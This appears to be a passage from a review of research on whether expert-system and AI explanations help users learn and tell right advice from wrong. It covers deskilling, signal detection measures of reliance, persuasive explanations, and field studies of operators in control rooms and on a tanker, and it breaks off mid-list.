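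In a third study, McCall and colleagues gave one group of accounting trainees a computer system that made reference material easy to find, and had another group search through printed documents. The computer group did better while they had the system, but several weeks later, without any materials, they remembered less and performed worse than the print group. This complicates Gregor and Benbasat's advice to make explanations as easy to reach as possible, since the effort of searching may help people remember what they find.

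#### Three days with an insolvency system

In *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations could help. They used INSOLVE, an expert system that advises whether a company in financial trouble should keep operating. The participants were 67 insolvency professionals in Australia who had an average of 21 months' experience and attended three days of training based on real cases.

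Some participants saw explanations only when they selected them. For the others, explanations appeared automatically and became more advanced during the training, from definitions to rule traces and finally to strategy explanations. This order followed Anderson's theory and the choices that novices and senior staff had made in the research group's earlier experiment. Arnold and colleagues also varied whether the screen showed 25 pieces of information about the company in alphabetical order or in a map based on how experts related them to each other.

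To measure learning, the researchers asked participants to arrange the same 25 items on a screen, with related items close together. Software converted each arrangement into a network and scored its similarity to the experts' network from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as strong agreement.

| Explanations | Layout | Participants | Final score | Change over the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Alphabetical | 12 | 0.197 | -0.015 |
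| Automatic | Alphabetical | 20 | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| On request | Expert map | 13 | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Automatic | Expert map | 22 | 0.274 | +0.036 |

Arnold and colleagues conclude that the expert map and automatic explanations both helped. The evidence is fairly good for the map but weak for automatic explanations. For the latter, they report a p-value of 0.10, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in the expected direction if the explanations had no effect. The more usual test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.20. Among people who had the map, automatic explanations raised the final score by only 0.002.

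The study also did not assign participants to groups at random. Each training session used a single version of the system, and firms sent their staff to whichever session was most convenient. The analysis adjusted for participants' initial scores, but some sessions could still have had more motivated people or livelier discussion than others.

The way Arnold and colleagues measured learning may also have favoured the expert map. People who had spent days looking at the experts' arrangement then had to produce their own, so some may have remembered the picture. *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise* (2012) offers better evidence that such layouts can improve judgment. In two laboratory experiments, with 115 and 78 accounting students, novices whose software interface was built around an expert's organisation of knowledge made complex assessments of fraud risk that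 were closer to those of experts.

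## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

People who learn little from an expert system may still use its advice well if its explanations help them tell right advice from wrong. An experiment can test this only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers count responses to right and wrong advice separately. Several of the best-known experiments on expert systems measured how much explanations increased people's agreement with the advice, which can rise even if their judgment doesn't improve.

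### When agreement and accuracy both rise

Suppose that the pump system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and that technicians accept or reject each one. A decision is correct if they accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one. These invented figures compare technicians who have no explanations with technicians who have one of two kinds:

| | No explanations | Explanations that persuade | Explanations that expose errors |
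|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Total accepted | 72 | 90 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 82 | 88 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 2.12 |
| Response criterion (c) | -0.29 | -1.08 | -0.22 |

The persuasive explanations raise agreement from 72 to 90 and correct decisions from 76 to 82, but the technicians also accept 14 wrong recommendations instead of 8. They could have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation unread, so most of the improvement requires no understanding of the pump. The explanations that expose errors hardly change agreement, but they halve the number of wrong recommendations the technicians accept and lead to the most correct decisions.

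The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Right recommendations seem more plausible to the technician on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion (c) is how plausible a recommendation has to seem before the technician accepts it. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means that the technician leans towards accepting.

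Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply these measures to advice from AI systems. They need only the proportion of right advice that people accept (H) and the proportion of wrong advice that they accept (F):

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Without explanations, H is 64/80 = 0.80 and F is 8/20 = 0.40, which gives d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. With the persuasive explanations, H is 0.95 and F is 0.70, which gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. The technicians' ability to tell correct from incorrect advice has barely changed, but their criterion has become much more lenient.

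The lenient criterion improves accuracy here only because the system is usually right. The persuasive explanations increase acceptance of right advice by 15 percentage points and of wrong advice by 30 points, so the technicians benefit only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it were right only half the time, their accuracy would fall from 70% to 62.5%.

The cost of each mistake matters too. The persuasive explanations prevent 12 wrong rejections and cause 6 wrong acceptances. If following a wrong recommendation costs more than twice as much as rejecting a right one, the technicians do more damage with these explanations than without them, even though they make fewer mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. Its formula for the best criterion, adapted here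 to accepting advice, is:

c = ln[(share of wrong advice × cost of accepting it) / (share of right advice × cost of rejecting it)] / d′

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best criterion for the technicians with persuasive explanations is ln(0.20/0.80)/1.12 = −1.24, which is even more lenient than the one they use. If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best criterion is 0, and they are far too ready to agree. Their readiness to agree can therefore be sensible when the advice concerns a cheap spare pump but reckless when it concerns a pump that cools a reactor.

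### Experiments that measured acceptance

Ye and Johnson based the explanations in their experiment with auditors on Toulmin's model of argument, which Gregor and Benbasat later used in their recommendations. According to TheorizeIt's *Argumentation theory*, Toulmin developed the model to explain how people argue in everyday life. Besides the claim, data, warrant and backing described earlier, an argument may have a qualifier, such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which is a statement of when the claim would not hold.

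Ye and Johnson used a simulated system that diagnosed problems in an audit. They gave 20 auditors trace, justification and strategy explanations, and measured how each type changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Justification changed those beliefs the most. This may be because, in Toulmin's model of argument, only a justification supplies the backing that someone who doubts a rule needs.

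However, this ranking measures how well explanations persuade. An increase in belief counts as a success whether or not the conclusion is sound, so the results do not show whether the auditors became better at recognising unsound conclusions. Also, none of the three types has to include a rebuttal. In the blocked-intake example, good backing for Rule 2 would make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, while the rebuttal "unless the intake is blocked" would give the technician a reason to check the intake.

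#### Insolvency professionals

Arnold, Herbert and colleagues (2006), whose research group later tried to counteract deskilling, used a larger sample and a fully functioning system in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*. They compared 64 partners and managers at insolvency firms with 82 senior and junior staff, whom they treated as novices. Participants could open both feedforward and feedback explanations.

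The novices used feedforward explanations more than the experts did, and the experts were more likely to use feedback explanations. The novices also preferred definitions and other declarative knowledge, while the experts preferred procedural knowledge. We would expect this if novices need to learn what the system's questions mean and experts mainly want to know how it used the answers.

People were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Among the experts, those who used more feedback explanations followed it more closely. But the experts chose how many to open, and those who already found the recommendation reasonable may have been more willing to read about it.

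Greater adherence was probably an improvement if the system was right. Collier, Leech and Clark (1999), in *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery*, had tested the research group's system, INSOLVE, with 17 experts and found it accurate. But the 2006 experiment measured adherence on a complex judgment task without mixing right and wrong recommendations, so it cannot show whether experts would have resisted a mistake. This gap is important because a firm would normally rely on its partners and managers to catch mistakes.

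#### Length and a confident tone

Some features of an explanation can increase acceptance without adding evidence. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data. Each came with a forecast for the next period, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and an explanation. The forecasts came from a decision support system that used a statistical model instead of rules.

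The explanations were short or long, and their wording conveyed strong or weak confidence. The students then made their own final forecasts. The closer their forecasts were to the system's, the more they had accepted its advice. Long and strongly confident explanations made the students more likely to accept the ranges.

Gönül and colleagues cite evidence that people often make good forecasts worse by adjusting them, so more acceptance may well be desirable in forecasting. But a developer can write a long, confident explanation for a bad forecast as easily as for a good one, and Gönül and colleagues also observe that almost no research had examined whether explanations help people accept forecasts *wisely*.

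### Experts who disagreed with the system

People with more knowledge of the subject might be harder to persuade. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, tested this with Dhaliwal's financial-analysis system, which researchers had built from the reasoning of six senior analysts. The participants were 18 professionals who regularly made commercial loan decisions and 27 students with training in accounting. They worked on one loan application in these steps:

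1. Each person read five years of the company's accounts and rated six aspects of its finances, such as its ability to pay its debts, from 1 to 10.
2. Groups of three, made up entirely of professionals or entirely of students, used the system together and agreed on a rating for each aspect. The system supplied analyses and explanations but no ratings.
3. Each person rated the six aspects again alone.

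The six analysts had also agreed on their own ratings of the company. Nah and Benbasat added up the differences between these and each group's ratings, so a lower total means closer agreement:

| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the six analysts after using the system | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Movement towards the analysts from the members' first ratings | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Distance between members' final ratings and their own group's | 9.7 | 4.9 |
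| Perceived usefulness of the system | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The professionals' and students' answers were about equally far from the analysts' at the start. Afterwards, the professionals' answers were further from the analysts' than the students' were. The professionals also agreed less with one another and were less impressed by the system. The gap between the professional and student groups was about a third of a point per question, and there were only 15 groups.

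Nah and Benbasat conclude that the system supports novices better than experts. However, they treat the six analysts' ratings as the correct answers, and the same six people supplied the system's analyses. A group that moved towards the system therefore moved towards the correct answer by definition, and a professional who had a good objection to the system could only lower the score.

One professional did raise a good objection. The system had concluded that the company was accepting lower sales from its assets in return for a higher profit margin. The professional agreed that sales were low but called it "a dangerous conclusion" to connect the two. A better computer might have raised the margin, and bad management might have caused the low sales. The data were true and the conclusion was plausible, but the same figures could have other causes, just as a blocked intake can explain the pump's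 symptoms.

Nah and Benbasat attribute the professionals' resistance partly to careful thought and partly to their personal investment in their own opinions. Both may have played a part, but the experiment cannot separate them because it did not include a recommendation known to be wrong. Careful professionals should reject such a recommendation and accept sound ones, while merely stubborn professionals would reject both.

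All the groups had explanations, so this comparison doesn't show their effect. In an experiment published in 2000, Nah and Benbasat found that explanations did more than the system's analyses to change group judgments. Arnold and colleagues' results also suggest that explanations can bring experts' judgments closer to a system's, at least when the experts choose to read them.

### When the system fails

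*Designing intelligent systems to handle system failures*, Nakatsu and Benbasat's 2006 experiment, tested how people solve problems when the system fails. The experiment varied whether the system provided deep explanations and whether it was more or less restrictive in how people could use it.

In the thesis on this research, Nakatsu explains that a highly restrictive system dictates how and in what order people use its procedures, while a less restrictive one lets them use the procedures however they like, in any order. A restrictive system for diagnosing pumps would ask about flow, the valve and vibration in that order, then report that the bearing was worn. A less restrictive one might let the technician start with vibration, try the diagnosis with the valve closed, or run Rule 1 alone and check its conclusion against the pump.

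In the experiment that dealt most directly with system failure, the less restrictive system, which gave users more freedom to work around it, worked better on problems where the system failed. Deep explanations had a less clear benefit. They helped mainly by somewhat improving users' understanding of the system, which led to better problem-solving.

This may be because explanations and control help in different ways. If the valve has stuck half shut, an explanation can draw attention to the false entry, but the technician still has to work out what correcting it would change. With a less restrictive system, the technician can change the entry and see the diagnosis disappear. This freedom takes time and knowledge to use, though, and a technician dealing with a disturbance may prefer a fixed sequence of questions.

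### Recent experiments with wrong advice

Recent studies usually include wrong advice on purpose. Most are about AI systems that learn from data, but some present the explanation as a rule.

#### Explanations in the form of rules

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some participants had no help, and some saw an AI system's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The rest also saw one of four explanations:

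- an if-then rule with conditions that the application met
- a chart of how much each detail counted for or against the loan
- three similar applications
- three counterfactuals, meaning altered versions of the application that show what would have to change for a different decision

Three of the eight predictions were wrong. Counterfactuals stood out because they improved overall accuracy and people relied on the AI more when it was right, even though participants found them less understandable.

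The rules in this experiment came from a separate program, not from a trace of the AI's reasoning. The AI was a random forest that combined the results of 100 decision trees. The program searched for a short rule that matched the forest's predictions at least 95% of the time, and participants saw the percentage of matches as the rule's "precision". A rule can match a wrong prediction perfectly, so its precision is not the chance that the prediction is right, although participants could easily confuse the two. MYCIN's certainty factors carried a similar risk of misunderstanding.

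Other numbers on the screen may have encouraged over-reliance. Participants read that the AI was about 83% accurate, but it was right in only five of the eight cases (62.5%) because Cau and Spano deliberately included extra errors to test for over-reliance. High confidence made people significantly more likely to follow a prediction, and two of the three wrong predictions came with high confidence.

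One person's discrimination is hard to measure with only three wrong predictions. Someone who accepts all three has an F of 1, for which z is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 3/3 becomes 3.5/4, or 0.875. The formula then gives a result, but changing a single decision would still alter it a great deal.

An earlier experiment by Cau and colleagues on stock trading gives some reason to prefer rules to examples. When the AI was wrong but displayed high confidence, people over-relied on it more if its explanations used examples than if they used rules or the importance of each detail. This comparison does not show that rules are better than no explanation.

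In an experiment on estimating prices, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that gave ranges of values instead of single values. These ranges resemble the conditions of a rule. For the pump, a range might be "vibration below 4 millimetres per second". Ranges were the only format that significantly improved people's understanding of the AI's predictions compared with no explanation.

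By the third block of the experiment, people who saw the ranges were also relying on the AI more often than people without explanations. The paper interprets this as greater trust. Understanding how a system makes its predictions may be a good reason to trust it, but we would also need to know how often people followed its incorrect predictions to judge whether they relied on it appropriately.

#### Separating right advice from wrong advice

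In the used-car experiment described in the first section, Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it divided its advice into parts. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations therefore increased appropriate reliance on average without making people better at rejecting errors, and Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

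Explanations sometimes fail to improve even average accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model that varied in persuasiveness. People who saw only the AI's prediction were fairly discerning, following it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy did not change.

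According to the paper, this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis in which Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve people's decisions compared with showing them the AI's prediction alone.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages:

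| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% |
| After also seeing its explanation | 48.8% |

All of the benefit came from the answer itself. Comparing only the first and last stages would have shown an improvement of almost 12 points, which the researchers might have credited to the explanation. Confidence rose slightly during the experiment, and the explanations made people more confident in their decisions without making those decisions better.

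#### People who ignore good advice

Under-reliance is also common. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and criminal reoffending. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, so the people in these studies were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, they would often have done better if they had changed them more readily.

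Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) were more willing to change their answers, but about as good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They switched to the AI's suggestion in about half of the cases in which they were wrong and it was right, and in about a third of the cases in which it was wrong. These rates also give a d′ of about 0.43. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch to a right suggestion, but only if they had no previous experience with AI.

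Persuasive explanations may be useful if people in a particular job reject too much good advice. But Berger and colleagues looked at 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its advice, with over 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern of people getting better at telling good advice from bad or becoming more willing to accept it.

Instead, they propose not showing people the AI's advice. One person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without having seen the advice. This method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it beat advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions. The advantage came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. The tiebreakers rejected only 47% of its wrong ones, so the method would not suit a job where following a wrong recommendation is especially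 dangerous. It also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be difficult on a night shift.

#### Reviews of medical studies

Two reviews of medical AI give different impressions of how often explanations help:

| Review | Studies that measured performance | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making in medicine | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Medical imaging | 34 | 23 | 4 | Not given |

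The first row comes from *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and the second from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The rows probably differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. The imaging review relied mainly on studies that measured accuracy before and after clinicians received help. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations. Some of that improvement may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations, as the three-stage experiment above illustrates.

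Counting studies also gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. But in two studies from the review of decision-making in medicine, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it. This is somewhat encouraging, because a bad explanation can be useful if it makes clinicians suspicious of bad advice.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

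Explanations may fail to expose errors because they take too much work to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task alone, they accept the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes a mistake much easier to see, or if people have more to gain from finding it.

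Experiments with mazes tested this idea. One compared the AI's prediction alone with several kinds of explanation. Participants over-relied on the AI least when the explanation made its mistakes most obvious, accepting none of its wrong answers. Even an incomplete explanation led to less over-reliance than a written one or the prediction alone.

These results suggest that the form of an explanation can matter more than how much information it contains. The researchers are cautious about the figure of zero, since a larger sample might have included someone who accepted a wrong answer. Mazes are also unusually easy to check because anyone can see that a route is blocked, whereas a technician reading about a worn bearing cannot see the bearing.

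#### Links to the evidence

An explanation can also make statements easier to check by linking each one to its evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this with a chatbot that made claims about a dataset. Some participants could open a citation in a floating window to see the analysis steps and their results. Others saw the computer code behind the claim or no explanation.

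In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had citations than when they had no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either code or no explanation. This pattern would be expected if citations helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. If citations only made claims more persuasive, they would have raised both ratings.

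Code records exactly how a program reached its answer, but it exposed wrong claims less well than the window did. The researchers suggest that the steps and results in the window were easier to use. A rule trace in an unfamiliar notation may have the same weakness as code, even if it matches the system's reasoning exactly. The participants rated the accuracy of claims but did not have to act on them, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about reliance.

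*Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who checked facts with the help of an AI system. Those who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less, while those who used its explanations more tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Participants chose what to read, so distrust may have led them to the evidence, rather than the evidence lowering their trust.

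#### Explanations that use what people already know

People can also check an explanation easily if it refers to something they can judge for themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists who diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy, averaged over cancerous and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. Both conditions included the AI's prediction, so the explanations are more likely to have caused the improvement than they would be in a before-and-after study.

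The explanations were associated with an average improvement of 2.8 points, but the benefit was uneven. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20, and did not change for 22.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations of an AI's wrong predictions could help members of the public reading radiology reports. When a person's first judgment and the AI's prediction were both wrong, seeing the explanation moved the person towards the right answer. An explanation that only persuaded people would have moved them towards the AI's answer instead. The researchers suggest that the explanation led people to reflect on their own decisions.

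The pump system could make some of its mistakes easy to find in the same way. Beside "the valve is open", it could show when the control system sent the command and link to an independent measurement of the valve's position, so the technician could discover the stuck valve in seconds. If the link led only to the signal that had supplied the false entry, the technician could check faster, but the check would confirm the mistake.

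The blocked intake is a harder case because a note that names it as another possible cause would also have to offer a quick test for it, such as checking the pressure at the intake. If the only test were to stop the pump and open it, a technician might reasonably decide that checking was more trouble than following the advice. An explanation cannot make that test easier, but it can at least show the technician that the cause is still uncertain.

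## Operators observed at work and in simulators

In most of the experiments on reliance, participants saw all the information on a screen and only had to judge the advice. Operators at work also have to collect the data, carry out the advice and deal with the consequences. They can make mistakes at any of these steps, but an explanation of the final advice covers only the step of judging it.

### Data gatherer and solution filter

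Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, described a typical session with a hypothetical "computer consultant":

1. The user starts the session.
2. The machine decides what data it needs, and the user supplies them.
3. The machine offers a solution.
4. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually justifies that solution.
5. The user accepts the solution or overrides it.

In this arrangement, the user gathers data for the machine and filters out bad solutions. A report on maintenance aids from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a real system much like this for troubleshooting clutch assembly machines on a production line. A technician wheels a cart with a monitor to the faulty station, plugs it in and selects the station from a menu. The remote computer specifies the tests, and the technician carries them out and enters the results.

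#### Responsibility without authority

The user remains responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine. But Woods doubts that users have this authority in practice, because they can only accept or reject the whole solution. In this situation, which Woods calls a double bind, users may always reject the machine's output, perhaps after finding some reason to call it unreliable, or never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

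In the pump example, a technician who ignores the advice and wrecks the bearing has to justify that decision to a manager, while one who follows it and shuts down a healthy pump can blame the system. A clear explanation does not remove these incentives and may strengthen them, because rejecting advice that came with a good reason is harder to justify.

Woods contrasts this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who usually takes over both authority and responsibility. The user of an expert system keeps the responsibility but loses control over how to investigate the problem.

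#### Filtering without support

To filter solutions, a user has to recognise wrong ones. Woods noted in 1985 that very little was known about how well people do this, how much expertise they need, or whether different types of explanation help. The experiments in the previous section address these questions, some using the signal detection measures that Woods had suggested.

Sometimes the user first has to work out what the advice is. A diagnostic system may list several possible causes with a number beside each, and the user must decide whether to act on the most likely cause or the most dangerous one. Woods adds that such numbers often only rank the possibilities, although they look like measurements. A cause with a score of 0.8 is not necessarily twice as likely as one with a score of 0.4.

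A cautious user could solve the problem independently and compare the answers. Woods likens this to installing duplicate equipment. Checking this way takes more of the user's time and works best if the person and the machine make different mistakes. If both rely on the same false valve signal, they can agree on a wrong answer.

#### Pressure to accept, and pressure not to explain

Developers often treated users' reluctance to accept advice as separate from the quality of the advice. Woods quotes a proposal to let physicians report facts they considered important, "even if they are not used internally". A physician who entered such a fact would naturally assume the system had considered it. A trace explanation could correct that assumption, but only if the physician noticed that the fact was missing from the trace.

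Some companies also had reasons to explain less. Woods had heard developers of commercial systems worry that a series of rule traces would help competitors build a similar product. Others feared that good explanations would turn their own staff into skilled diagnosticians, who might leave and compete with the company.

Woods concludes that designers should judge the person and the machine together, as a "joint cognitive system". Together they should perform better than either could alone, but they can perform worse than the machine would without a person. In one example, a circuit designer's software places all but five of the wires. The designer doesn't know why the program placed the rest of the wires as it did, and so has to think through the whole problem from the beginning to finish the job.

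### Technicians who followed and technicians who took part

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to troubleshoot an electromechanical device. According to the FAA's account, only technicians who worked actively on the problem, and did more than the system requested, completed the tasks. Those who only followed its requests failed on all but the most trivial faults.

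The FAA report lists several weaknesses of systems that control the diagnosis, and states that all of them appeared in this study. The pump system could have the same weaknesses, and a trace explanation would help with only some of them:

| What goes wrong | In the pump example | What a trace explanation offers |
|---|---|---|
| The system never asks for something the technician knows | Maintenance fitted a new bearing yesterday | Names the bearing, but provides no way to enter the repair |
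| The technician doesn't know what the system is trying to find out | The system asks about a valve while the technician is thinking about the bearing | The goal and rule behind the question |
| The technician enters the wrong data or misreads a request | The technician enters "the valve is open" when it has stuck half shut | A list of entries to check |
| The fault is one that the experts did not foresee or forgot to mention | The intake is blocked | True entries and correctly applied rules |

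The last weakness is that expert systems are what engineers call brittle. They work well on familiar problems and fail abruptly on unfamiliar ones. The FAA report calls this a "tragic irony", because the systems fail on the difficult problems, where people most need help. The operator then has to solve a hard problem without the practice that easier ones would have provided.

The passive technicians followed the system's requests faithfully, and many of their sessions never produced a solution to accept or reject. Researchers who measure reliance by giving operators a finished recommendation would miss this kind of failure.

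However, technicians counted as active based on their own behaviour, and those who already understood the device may have been both more willing to go beyond the system's requests and better at finding the fault. The study also compared ways of working with the system, not different explanations, so we can't tell whether better explanations would have made the passive technicians more active.

### Diagnosis over the telephone

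The technicians could at least examine the device themselves. *Expert systems in (inter)action* (2000) deals with the harder task of diagnosing faults in document machines over the telephone. The chapter criticises developers for concentrating on how to divide tasks between people and machines. It argues that building tools that allow for the fundamental differences between human action and machine operation is more important. Developers who overlook these differences tend to put most of the knowledge into the system and leave the user with little to do except enter data and look things up.

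Even entering data requires judgment when the customer is on the telephone. Suppose a customer says the copier "keeps eating the paper", and the system offers two options, "paper jams at the feeder" and "paper jams at the exit". The operator has to ask a question the customer can answer, interpret the answer and choose an option. If the choice is wrong, the system will apply its rules to a false fact.

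A trace explanation would then report that the paper jams at the feeder, because that is what the system received. It would not show that the customer had said something vaguer. Showing where each fact came from, as suggested earlier, would help here. For example, the explanation could keep the customer's own words beside the selected option.

An employee helping a customer by telephone also needs an explanation that works for both of them. A rule might be enough to convince the trained employee, but the customer may have to open a panel or wait for an engineer, and will want to know why. Physicians similarly need reasons to give their patients.

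### Simulated control rooms

Researchers can study plant operators more safely in a simulator than in a real plant, and they can choose the faults. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994, *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*) built a knowledge-based system that detected faults in a simulated nuclear power plant and inferred their causes and consequences. One group of operators used it, while a control group did the same task in a model of a normally equipped control room.

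Sassen and colleagues questioned whether the system would help operators. It would give them more information, but it might also leave them with too little to think about if they only had to follow its advice, or overload them by adding another system to understand and check.

The operators with the system did better on malfunctions caused by several failures at once and on malfunctions they had not practised in training. This need not contradict the FAA report's view that expert systems fail on difficult problems, because a fault can be new to the operator without being new to the system. The result supports using a system to extend an operator's knowledge to faults that the system's builders anticipated. It is much weaker evidence about faults that neither the operator nor the builders expected.

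*Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* compares how operators in a main control room diagnosed faults using their original method and using one that included an expert system. The system suggested which abnormal operating procedures (written instructions for handling particular disturbances) were likely to apply. The system made diagnosis easier and reduced errors.

If a suggested procedure lists the symptoms it is meant for, an operator can check it more easily than a bare diagnosis by comparing those symptoms with the instrument readings. But quick suggestions could also make an operator settle on one explanation too soon and stop considering others. Woods warned about this kind of fixation and asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would reduce it or make it worse.

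Both evaluations compared working with a system to working without one, so neither isolates the effect of explanations. Sassen and colleagues' system included causes and consequences in its output, so the benefit could have come from the diagnosis, the predicted consequences, or both.

### A piloting system on an oil tanker

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed the Shipboard Piloting Expert System (SPES) to help crews navigate tankers in Alaska. *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems* (Grabowski and Sanborn, 2003) describes a test of SPES on a working ship, the 973-foot *Exxon Benicia*. The system was part of the ship's electronic chart display. It issued alarms and recommended courses and times to turn, with explanations in text.

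The study lasted two years and covered 16 voyages through Prince William Sound, each with an inbound and an outbound passage of about 12 hours. It included 91 operators: 48 mates, 29 masters (captains) and 14 local pilots. The researchers chose at random which passages crews would make with SPES, and on the others they switched it off and left the ordinary navigation system running. This made the comparison fairer than if crews had chosen for themselves.

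Grabowski and Sanborn divided the passages into 247 legs and classified each by "voyage stress". This measured the conditions outside, such as wind, ice, traffic, visibility and the width of the channel, and not how anxious the crew felt. The table shows which setup gave better results, with p-values in brackets:

| Measure | Low stress | Medium stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the planned track | SPES (0.82) | Ordinary system (0.09) | Ordinary system (0.05) |
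| Distance from other vessels | SPES (0.03) | SPES (0.06) | Ordinary system (0.14) |
| Consistency in keeping to the track | SPES (0.09) | No difference (0.99) | Ordinary system (below 0.01) |
| Consistency in distance from other vessels | SPES (below 0.01) | SPES (0.48) | Ordinary system (below 0.01) |

SPES helped mainly in easy conditions. In hard conditions, crews generally did better without it, although they touched the screen significantly more often when they had it. Grabowski and Sanborn interpret this as crews continuing to use a system that no longer helped them. The extra touches could also mean that crews had trouble finding what they needed. One master said SPES was helpful "when he had time to absorb all of its information", but less so when he needed critical information quickly.

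Several limitations make these results less certain. The study treats p-values as high as 0.09 as significant and tested many measures. Only 39 legs were high-stress, partly because Exxon encouraged its crews to avoid high-stress conditions after the spill. Legs from the same voyage also share a crew, so they are not fully independent.

The second measure in the table, how close other vessels came, is also odd because Grabowski and Sanborn counted a *smaller* distance as better. They note that earlier studies associated small distances with keeping close to the intended track. But passing closer to another ship is not obviously safer, so the apparent improvement under low and medium stress may not be real.

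Mates reported a higher workload with SPES than without it, and both mates and pilots needed more effort to use it than masters did. Pilots had more confidence in the ordinary system than in SPES, as did mates for most tasks.

The researchers switched the alarms, recommendations and explanations on and off together, so we can't tell whether the explanations contributed to the poor results under high stress. Still, the results suggest that an explanation that suits a quiet passage may be too long for a busy one. Plant operators similarly told Huuskonen that they had little time to read during a disturbance.

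The results seem to conflict with those of Sassen and colleagues, whose system helped most with difficult faults. Besides the different tasks, the reason may be that the two studies involved different kinds of difficulty. An unfamiliar fault is hard because the operator lacks knowledge, which an expert system can supply. A narrow channel in bad weather is hard partly because the operator must watch so much at once, and another source of information adds to that load.

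### Systems that operators can question and redirect

*How to make automated systems team players* proposes two basic requirements for automation that people can work with. Users need to see what the system is doing and what it will do next (observability), and they need to be able to redirect it when they see a reason to intervene (directability). A trace explanation helps with observability, mostly by showing what the system has already done. It helps with directability only if the user can also change a fact or steer the investigation. Nakatsu and Benbasat's less restrictive system, which worked better when the system failed, gave users some of this freedom.

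Chevron tried to give refinery operators more control with a prototype called OPAS (Operator Advisor System). Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues (1990), in *Expert System Trains, Advises Process Operators*, describe how it worked:

1. It took a snapshot of the relevant readings from the plant's monitoring computer.
2. It converted each number into a word, such as "high", "OK" or "low".
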